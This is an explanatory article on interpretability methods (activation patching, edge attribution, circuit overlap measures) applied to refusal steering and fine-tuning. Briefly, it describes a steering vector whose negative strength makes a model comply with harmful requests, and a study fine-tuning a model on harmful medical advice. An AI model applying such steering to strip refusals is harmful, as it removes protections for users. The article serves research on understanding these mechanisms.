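# How steering and fine-tuning change a language model's circuits, and whether those changes match its behaviour

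## What is a circuit, and how can steering or fine-tuning change one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers often want to change how a finished model behaves, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests or do better at arithmetic. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that the original training fixed. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, contrast both with prompting, which changes only the input. They also note that an operator can switch steering off at any moment, while fine-tuning is hard to reverse.

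Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks. They want to know where steering or fine-tuning changes a model, and how large the change is. They usually study circuits, which are parts of the network that are enough to reproduce a given behaviour. Most of this work uses open models of modest size, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters up to models with about 8 billion, because researchers need access to the model's internal activations.

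### The transformer as a graph

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which consists of several attention heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that runs through all the layers at a given position as the residual stream. A head or MLP "reads" from the stream in the sense that its input is a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

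r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of that layer's attention block, and m(i) is the output of its MLP. r(0) is the token's embedding, and a last step converts the final stream into logits.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever a head in layer 2 writes is still there in layer 20, unless a component in between writes the opposite. The head can therefore affect an MLP in layer 20 directly. This makes the model a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from the output of each component to the input of every later one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. There are far more edges. Researchers can also choose smaller nodes, such as single MLP neurons, of which the models that Li and Subramani studied have between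 229,376 and 350,208. Other researchers use learned features as nodes, which they get from a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers.

Only attention heads move information from one token position to another, and Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts. The QK part (query and key) determines how much the head attends to each earlier position. The OV part (output and value) determines what the head copies from those positions into the residual stream. Researchers can study the two parts separately by recording the attention patterns in one run and reusing them unchanged in a second, so that only the OV part can respond to a change.

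*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers found a few "name mover" heads near the end of the network. At the last position, the QK part of these heads puts an average attention probability of 0.59 on the correct name. To test the OV part, the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name and checked whether that name was then among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. An intervention could change the QK part, in which case the head might still copy correctly but attend to "John", or it could change the OV part, so that the head would still attend to "Mary" but write something else.

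### Activation patching

An attention head can be active during a task without contributing to the answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers use activation patching. They replace its activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

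1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the stored value from the Louvre run. All later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the patch moves the output towards "Paris", the MLP's output carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching only reveals components whose activations differ substantially between the two runs, so here it does not reveal those that handle English grammar or the fact that the answer should be a place. If the researchers had patched from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, they would have found the components that track the language of the text.

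The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the "clean" one, whose behaviour we want to explain, and the Louvre prompt is the "corrupted" one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer "Rome". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree. Two heads that can each do a job alone both look unnecessary, because corrupting just one changes nothing. If the job needs both heads, restoring just one changes nothing, so neither looks sufficient.

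Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. To test a single edge, researchers use path patching, which lets the replaced value reach only one later component. Testing every edge this way takes too long in a model with a hundred thousand edges, so most studies estimate the effect of each patch from gradients, commonly using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

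### Circuits and faithfulness

Once every edge or node has a score, the researcher keeps the important ones. A circuit C is a subgraph of the full graph M that is enough to reproduce the behaviour being studied. To test whether a subgraph is enough, the researcher runs the model with everything outside it switched off.

The simplest way to switch a component off is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the output's average value. They replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Using this method, they found a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Other researchers instead insert the values from the corrupted prompt.

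Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of the behaviour, M the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component is off. The usual choice for m is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. On the Mary and John task GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56. To take invented numbers, if the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model on this measure.

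The faithfulness ratio can exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, and a circuit without such heads can score above the full model. Definitions of faithfulness also vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word for the divergence between the output distributions of the model and the circuit, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues keep the ratio but also test completeness by switching off the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If little of the behaviour survives, the circuit contained most of what mattered. High faithfulness alone does not rule out a second, redundant route elsewhere in the network.

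Mueller and colleagues also stress that the corrupted prompt and the measure m largely define the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with a random name, the resulting circuit is for preferring "Mary" to a random name, which is a different task from preferring "Mary" to "John". Comparing circuits before and after an intervention therefore requires keeping the corrupted prompt and the measure the same.

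### The two interventions as equations

Steering changes the residual stream at one layer or several. In the simplest form, for an activation h at the chosen layer,

h ← h + α·s

where s is the steering vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, apply this to refusal. One of their vectors is a difference of means:

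s = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

They computed the vector from 128 prompts of each kind, at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They added it at every position in the prompt and the generated text. A positive α makes the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative α makes it comply with harmful ones.

Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices instead. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry of every matrix. The cheaper method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced freezes each original matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

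W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W but a low rank r. *BLoB* (2024) cites a typical case in which W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8. B and A together then have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, developers can merge BA into W so that the tuned model needs no extra computation to run.

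At a given strength, steering adds the same vector α·s whatever the text, while a LoRA update adds BAx, which depends on the input x to the weight matrix it modifies. The LoRA update can therefore act strongly on some texts and hardly at all on others, and this difference affects what circuit analysis can find.

Other kinds of training also change the weights. Preference training, such as direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to those they rejected. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs receive higher rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) examines its effects by scoring edges. In direct weight editing, developers change selected weights to alter something specific, such as a stored fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*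 (2026) first locates a circuit, then edits only parameters inside it.

### What "the circuit" refers to in each case

Steering does not change the model's weights or, for a given text, any activations before the steering layer. A researcher can trace the path of the added vector. Cheng and colleagues run the model on the same text with and without the vector, and patch between these two runs instead of between two prompts. They consider only edges from the steering layer onwards, which leaves 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. In their version of the faithfulness formula, m is the logit difference between the next token that the model produces with steering and the one it produces without, m(∅) is the value for the unsteered model, and m(M) is the value for the fully steered one. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit transmits the vector's whole effect on this measure. Such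 a circuit does not explain how the unsteered model recognises a harmful request, because the comparison leaves out whatever the two runs have in common.

Fine-tuning doesn't add a single vector that researchers can trace, so they usually pick a task and compare its circuits in the original and fine-tuned models. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) keeps the edges whose scores are above the 95th percentile in each circuit and lists those that training "added" or "deleted". An "added" edge already existed in the original model, but its score rose above the threshold after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning creates no components or connections, and neither does LoRA once its update is merged into W.

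A steering circuit describes a change between two runs of a model. A fine-tuning study compares two task circuits, each of which describes a difference between prompts. If one study reported that steering works through 10% of a model's edges, and another that fine-tuning replaced 10% of the edges in a task circuit, the two figures would measure different things. For a direct comparison, researchers would extract the steered model's circuit using the same task and prompts as for the fine-tuned model.

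### Four things that can change

Much confusion comes from treating a change in a model's weights, activations, measured circuit or behaviour as a change in another of these. Three of these form a causal chain, in which the weights and input produce the activations, and the activations produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while steering changes the activations directly. Activations also differ between prompts without any intervention, so a difference in activations alone is weak evidence of anything.

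The measured circuit is a researcher's description of the model, not a part of this chain, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and the related relevance patching, to extract circuits for the same tasks from the same models. On average, only about 23% of the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

Behaviour also needs to be measured separately, because circuit studies mostly score next-token logits, whereas users see whole answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore build the circuit from logit differences averaged over the positions of a response, but judge the steering by the share of complete answers in which the model does not refuse.

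The four do not always change together, even within a single model. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, "backup" heads that normally play no part began to copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Different components then produce the behaviour, which changes much less than the loss of the original heads would suggest. Conversely, fine-tuning could change the model's answers by reweighting a circuit rather than rewiring it. For example, every edge could act more strongly while the circuit's topology, meaning its list of nodes and edges, stayed the same.

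## How is a change in a circuit turned into a number?

Researchers quantify a change in a circuit by applying the same procedure to the model with and without the intervention. They choose prompts, a reference run to patch from and an output metric. Then they score every edge, keep the edges with the largest scores, and compare the two results. Each step involves choices, so two studies of the same pair of models can report quite different numbers.

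### Choosing prompts and a metric

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect arithmetic errors. Each prompt contains a simple sum and its solution, and the model must judge whether the solution is valid. The prompts come in pairs, one with an error such as "5 + 8 = 16" and one without. The metric is the difference between the logits of "invalid" and "valid". The researchers generated 6,000 pairs for each of eight sentence templates and kept only those that the model classified correctly, since it makes little sense to look for an error-detection circuit on prompts where the model misses the error.

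This filter can distort a before-and-after comparison. A fine-tuned model may answer more prompts correctly than the original, and if each version's circuit is measured only on the prompts that version gets right, part of the difference between the circuits comes from the difference in prompts. Researchers can restrict both versions to the prompt pairs that both get right, but this leaves out the prompts on which the intervention changed whether the model answered correctly.

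The clean and corrupted prompts must also line up token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes this requirement for all the edge-scoring methods described below. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between a false claim in the prompt and what they learned in training. Because of the alignment requirement, they could score edges only when the claim was a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball"), not when a longer passage repeated and rephrased it.

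### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass.

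Take an edge from node u to node v. Node u outputs z_u in the clean run and z′_u in the corrupted run. The input to v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so patching this edge shifts that input by z′_u − z_u. Call the clean input x_v, and let L be a loss that rises when the model does worse, for example the logit difference with its sign reversed. The exact effect of the patch is

effect = L(x_v + z′_u − z_u) − L(x_v)

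For a small shift, a function changes by roughly its slope times the shift. This first-order Taylor approximation gives the EAP score:

effect ≈ (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v in the clean run, and one backward pass computes it for all nodes. A positive score means corrupting the edge worsens performance, so the edge supports the behaviour, while a negative score means the edge works against it.

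The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, which is often untrue. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP's estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects.

EAP can also miss an important edge. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), where x is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its slope and the EAP score are both zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to its input makes almost no difference, although a full patch might redirect that attention.

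The same researchers describe another way to miss a component. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and these effects can have opposite signs. In an invented example, the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

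Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined how large such errors are for attention heads and MLP components. If δ is the change in a component's activation and g the gradient, then

true effect = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Across 14 combinations of model and task, its average error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2 small, a head that ranked 7th by real patching on the Mary and John task came 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small.

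Zhang and Wang trace most of the estimate's error to the layers after the patched component. Fine-tuning may change those layers, so a head's estimated score could rise or fall even if its true effect stayed the same. Actually patching the highest-scoring components in both versions of the model would reveal such cases, but only among components that the estimate ranked high enough to be checked.

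### EAP with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG to deal with flat slopes. Instead of using the gradient at the clean prompt alone, it averages gradients along a straight line between the two prompts:

score = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. At each step the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method takes up to five times as long as EAP.

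In the min(x, 1) example, the five blends are x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying that by the shift of −2 gives an estimate of −0.8. The true change is −1, and plain EAP's estimate was 0.

Averaging over the blended prompts also allows a more general metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the normal one. EAP fails with this metric because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is also zero, whereas the blended prompts give a usable gradient.

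Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG found one with far fewer. For naming a capital's country, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every size. But on the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, whereas a circuit built from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

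EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the real patching effects than EAP's did, and it did better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit. But it did not consistently estimate the effects more accurately, and its ranking of all the edges was somewhat further from the true one. EAP-IG is therefore better evidence of which edges are strongest than of how strong each one is, so a measure of circuit change that uses the size of the scores needs more checking than one that uses only the list of top edges.

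### Scores for one kind of patch do not carry over to another

A connection's score depends on the reference run as much as on the method. The same connection can matter a lot if a researcher sets it to zero, and little if they replace it with an average or a value from another input. To test how well attribution scores match true effects, a researcher needs to measure the effect of every connection. This usually takes too much compute in a language model, but Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did it in a much smaller network that models motion vision in the fruit fly. The network's wiring follows the fly's anatomy and has 604 classes of connection. Dhawan intervened on each class in ten trained versions of the network, for two behaviours, and compared the effects with attribution scores.

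Dhawan compared EAP scores with the true effects of replacing a connection's value with an average. Scores computed for that same replacement ranked connections much as the true effects did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Scores computed for setting a connection to zero had a correlation of only 0.13 with those effects.

The mismatch did much less harm to finding the most important connections. Dhawan measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a connection from the true top 20 scores higher than one from outside it. The AUROC was 0.97 for the matched scores and 0.93 for the mismatched ones. Still, even with matched EAP scores, only about 13 of the true top 20 connections ranked in the top 20.

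Dhawan's tests used a fly-vision network rather than a transformer, so the numbers may differ in language models. Integrated gradients also agreed less well with the true effects than plain EAP did in these tests, the reverse of what results on GPT-2 might suggest. But the mismatch arises because a score estimates the effect of one particular replacement, which is true in any network. If a study replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt before fine-tuning and with zeros afterwards, it would find large changes in edge scores even if training had changed nothing.

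### Deciding which edges to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores, or a fixed percentage of all edges. Li and Subramani, for instance, test 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of nodes. Using absolute scores retains edges that work against the behaviour. A fixed k makes two circuits equally large, but either one may fail to reproduce the behaviour.

Other studies look for the smallest faithful set of edges. Bertolazzi and colleagues scored edges on 5,000 prompt pairs per template, then used another 1,000 pairs to find the smallest number of top-scoring edges that kept faithfulness between 99% and 101%. They needed between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. This method ties the circuit to the behaviour, but the circuits before and after an intervention can differ in size, and some comparison measures are very sensitive to that difference.

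Hanna and colleagues choose edges with a greedy search instead of sorting them by score, because the search gave more faithful circuits. They also remove any node without an incoming or outgoing edge in the circuit, since it cannot carry information from the prompt to the output. On subject–verb agreement, this pruning removed everything from EAP's circuits with 100 and 200 edges, because high-scoring edges do not necessarily form a connected circuit.

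Tied scores can also affect the measured overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many attention heads had the same score, and breaking these ties at random reduced a high overlap between top-10 lists to about 0.03.

### Measures of overlap

Let A be the set of edges in the circuit before the intervention and B the set after it. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either set:

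J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The overlap coefficient, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call intersection over minimum, divides by the size of the smaller set:

O = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index can disagree when the circuits differ in size. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a circuit of 245 edges for one kind of arithmetic error and a circuit of 53 edges for another, with 49 edges in common. The overlap coefficient is 49/53, or 0.92, which suggests that the circuits are nearly the same, but the Jaccard index is 49/249, or 0.20. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the Jaccard index would have been only 53/245, or 0.22. The Jaccard index can therefore be low when an intervention has enlarged a circuit without replacing any of it, and the overlap coefficient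 can be high despite the enlargement.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the top 5% of edges on each side. If two sets of equal size share a fraction f of their edges, their Jaccard index is J = f/(2 − f), which is lower than f unless the sets are identical or share no edges. Pandere and colleagues count an index above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low. Circuits of equal size must therefore share more than 75% of their edges to count as having high overlap, and two that share 45% count as having low overlap.

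Neither measure has a fixed value that means "no change". In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. Changing only the prompts can therefore make it look as if the model's circuit has changed substantially.

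### Measures of ranking and strength

Overlap measures ignore the order of the edges within each set, and an edge that slips from 10th to 11th place counts as fully lost. Rank correlation uses the order of all N candidate edges instead. If d is the difference between an edge's two ranks, and no scores are tied, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Kendall's correlation compares two lists of edges, ranked by their effect on the task before and after the change, by counting how many pairs of edges are in the same order in both. It needs no cut-off, but Hanna and colleagues object that it gives every edge the same weight. Most edges hardly affect the task, so the total mostly reflects edges whose order is close to arbitrary.

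Rank-biased overlap gives the top of the list more weight. Let A(d) be the share of edges that the two lists have in common in their first d places. Then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. At p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight. A new edge in first place lowers the result far more than one in tenth place.

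To measure strength, the researcher has to keep the scores themselves. For each edge e, the signed difference is

Δ(e) = s_after(e) − s_before(e)

and one way to summarise these differences is to divide the sum of their absolute values by the sum of the absolute scores before the intervention. Signs matter here because an edge that goes from +0.5 to −0.5 has reversed its role, while its absolute score is unchanged. Some researchers report only the share of edges whose sign stays the same, which detects reversals but no change in size.

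Pandere and colleagues report several of these measures for the same comparison. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the top 50 edges before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests) had a Jaccard index of 0.39, which corresponds to 28 shared edges and an overlap coefficient of 0.56. Of the 72 edges in either list, 65 (90%) had the same sign in both models. Across all edges, the Spearman correlation was between 0.69 and 0.72 in each of the three model families studied. A study that reported only one of these four measures could make the change look large or small, depending on the measure.

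### A toy example

Suppose a model has 1,000 candidate edges, and we keep the ten with the highest scores. After an intervention, the new top ten shares 6 edges with the old one. The two sets contain 14 distinct edges in total, so the Jaccard index is 6/14, or 0.43, and the overlap coefficient is 6/10, or 0.60.

If the second set had been picked at random, each of its 10 edges would have had a 1% chance of being in the first set. We would then expect 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1 shared edges on average, far fewer than the 6 observed. This shows that the circuits are related, but not that the intervention replaced the other four edges, because two circuits extracted from an unchanged model may also differ.

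The table compares two changes that each replace four edges and two changes that replace none. In the first column, the four weakest edges drop to zero and four new edges take their scores. In the second, four new edges take the top four places, the six strongest old edges move down to places five to ten in the same order, and the rest drop to zero. Edges are ranked by absolute score. The rank-biased overlap is calculated over the first ten places and rescaled so that identical lists score 1.

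| Measure | Four weakest edges replaced | Four new edges at the top | Every score halved | Every sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute differences, relative to the old scores | 0.36 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

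Only rank-biased overlap and the score differences distinguish the first two columns. When every score halves, the overlap and ranking measures all stay at 1, even though every effect is half as large. The score differences are larger for this halving (0.50) than for replacing the four weakest edges (0.36), whereas the Jaccard index shows a major change for the replacement and none for the halving.

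Normalised faithfulness would not reveal the halving either, because the circuit's effect and the full model's effect both fall by half. A fixed cut-off would show a change, but a misleading one. If the researcher kept every edge with a score of at least 0.3, halving the scores would shrink the circuit from eight edges to five. Three edges would seem to have disappeared, when all ten had weakened in the same proportion.

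Score differences depend on the scale of the metric, so if fine-tuning makes all of a model's logits larger, the edge scores can grow without any change in the edges' relative importance. Dividing each score by the total removes this effect, but it also hides a change that halves every score. Any error in EAP or EAP-IG also carries over into the score differences. A careful study would report overlap and strength separately and confirm the largest differences by actually patching those edges. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits, so that others can take each edge's importance into account.

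### Comparing two explanations and explaining the change

All these measures compare two descriptions that the researcher made separately. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that this is not enough. Separate explanations of the original and tuned models cover why each behaves as it does, but not why their behaviour differs. A component can change without affecting the behaviour in question, or change under any further training, whatever the data. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want researchers to start from a measured change in behaviour and test which internal differences cause it.

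In their main example, they used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care in 29% of cases, and fine-tuning lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). As a control, they trained a "placebo" model in the same way on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly.

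To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from both versions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Among the 20 features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active, including one for confusion and mood symptoms and one for acute injuries and burns. None of these eight was among the tuned model's 20 most active features. Somebody who examined only those 20 would have seen the two features that fine-tuning introduced, which ranked first and second, but missed the eight it had suppressed.

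This result is unsurprising, because a suppressed feature is unlikely to appear in a list of the most active ones, but it is a good reason to examine the original model too. A simple subtraction of feature activities was enough to find the suppressed features, so the result does not show that comparing two explanations is insufficient. The subtraction cannot establish whether any of these changes caused the worse advice.

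In their patching experiments, Ciaperoni and colleagues ran the original and tuned models on the same prompts and replaced the tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer, where the two models differed most, with those of the original. The rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. The opposite patch, from the tuned model into the original, lowered the rate by 18.3 points. Patching at an early layer had no significant effect, and neither did patching the placebo model at the third-to-last layer. These results tie the activations at this layer to the change in advice, but they do not show which features in the layer are responsible.

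The same idea could work for edges. A researcher could take z_u from the tuned model and z′_u from the original on the same prompt, and use the change in behaviour as the metric, instead of scoring a task circuit in each version and comparing the lists. The result would resemble the steering circuits of Cheng and colleagues, but steering leaves the later layers' weights the same in both runs. Fine-tuning may change those weights, in which case an activation patched in from the original model passes through the changed weights and restores only part of the original computation.

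## Where in the network does a steering vector have its effect?

A steering vector enters the model at one layer and can change the answer only through the components after that layer or by reaching the final logits directly. To find out which of these routes matter, Cheng and colleagues traced refusal steering in three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). Steering raised the models' refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from at most 1% to at least 97%.

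### Tracing the vector through a whole answer

EAP-IG normally compares two prompts and scores a single next token. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt it because they patch between a steered and an unsteered run on the same text and want to explain a whole answer.

Their score for an edge from node u to node v is

score = (u_steered − u_unsteered)ᵀ · (1/T) Σ ∇_v m(H + (i/T)·α·S), summed over i = 1, …, T

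H contains the unsteered activations at the steering layer, S repeats the steering vector at every token position, and m is the logit difference. With T = 10, the model runs with the vector at a tenth of its strength, then two tenths, and so on up to full strength. (In practice the researchers take the midpoint of each step, which is more accurate at no extra cost.)

To cover a whole answer, they let the steered model write one, then feed it back to the model token by token, with and without steering. At each position, m is the logit of the token the steered run ranks highest minus the logit of the token the unsteered run ranks highest.

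Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe. The steered model begins "I cannot help" and the unsteered model begins "Here". At the first position, m compares "I" with "Here". After "I", the steered run might favour "cannot" and the unsteered run "can". After "I cannot", both probably favour "help", so that position is skipped. In Gemma 2 2B the two runs disagreed at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, or about a quarter. An edge's final score is its average over the positions where the runs disagree, across all the answers. The resulting circuit therefore covers the points where steering changes which token the model favours, and leaves out the ordinary production of language in between.

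The researchers also fed in the unsteered answers, to see which edges move the model away from them, and they steered both towards and away from refusal. The main circuits combine all this data. A logit difference involves only two tokens, so they also tried a metric that measures how much closer the whole output distribution is to the steered run's than to the unsteered run's. This metric produced similarly faithful circuits.

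### How much of the network the effect needs

To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steered the model but set every edge outside the circuit to its unsteered value. They called a circuit faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference. This took 900 of 8,790 edges (10%) in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 (11%) in Llama 3.2 3B, and 16,100 of 195,865 (8%) in Qwen 3 8B. When they let only the edges outside the circuit carry the effect, faithfulness was close to zero, so the remaining 90% or so of the edges do not contain a second route that can produce the steering effect by itself.

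These figures describe next-token logits along a fixed answer, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 would not necessarily refuse 85% of requests if it wrote its own answers. The prompts used to find the circuits also came from the same test sets as those used to test them, so faithfulness may be somewhat lower on new prompts.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that, in four open-weight models, 28% to 48% of the upstream components kept 88% to 101% of the effect of refusal steering. The remaining components mostly failed to produce refusals when steered alone. These percentages are shares of components, while the 10% from Cheng and colleagues is a share of edges, so the higher figures don't show that the circuit is less sparse. A circuit can include a large share of a model's components and still use few of the connections between them.

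The strongest edges in Cheng and colleagues' circuits lead to MLPs more often than to any other component. In Gemma 2 2B, MLPs receive 7% of the candidate edges but 50 of the top 100. Another 34 go directly to the final step that computes the logits, and 16 go to the value inputs of attention heads, which determine what a head copies. None go to the query or key inputs, which determine where a head attends, although these receive 69% of the candidate edges. The pattern is weaker further down the ranking. In Qwen 3 8B, queries receive 5% of the top 1,500 edges but 37% of the edges in the whole circuit.

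### Swapping circuits between vectors

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors for the same behaviour in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first is a difference of means, and the other two are trained. One is trained to raise the probability of example answers that show the wanted behaviour. The other is trained on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one. Within each model, all three vectors act at the same layer.

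The vectors themselves are not very similar. Their pairwise cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. They are still more similar than chance would predict, because two random vectors with 3,072 entries, as in Llama 3.2 3B, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

The circuits had much more in common. The overlap coefficient between a smaller circuit for one vector and a larger circuit for another was consistently about 90% or higher. Chance would give about 14% for the largest Gemma circuits compared, which contain 13.7% of the edges. The coefficient can be high even when one circuit is much larger than the other, but circuits of equal size also overlapped strongly, which is better evidence that the vectors use the same edges.

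Even a high overlap could leave out a few edges that one of the vectors needs. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a swap test:

1. Find the smallest faithful circuit for one vector, say the difference of means.
2. Steer the model with a different vector.
3. Set every edge outside the first vector's circuit to its unsteered value.
4. Measure how much of the second vector's effect remains, using answers that the model wrote under the second vector.

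Every combination of vector and circuit kept most of its faithfulness. Randomly chosen control circuits, twice as large as the smallest faithful ones, recovered less than 10% of the effect.

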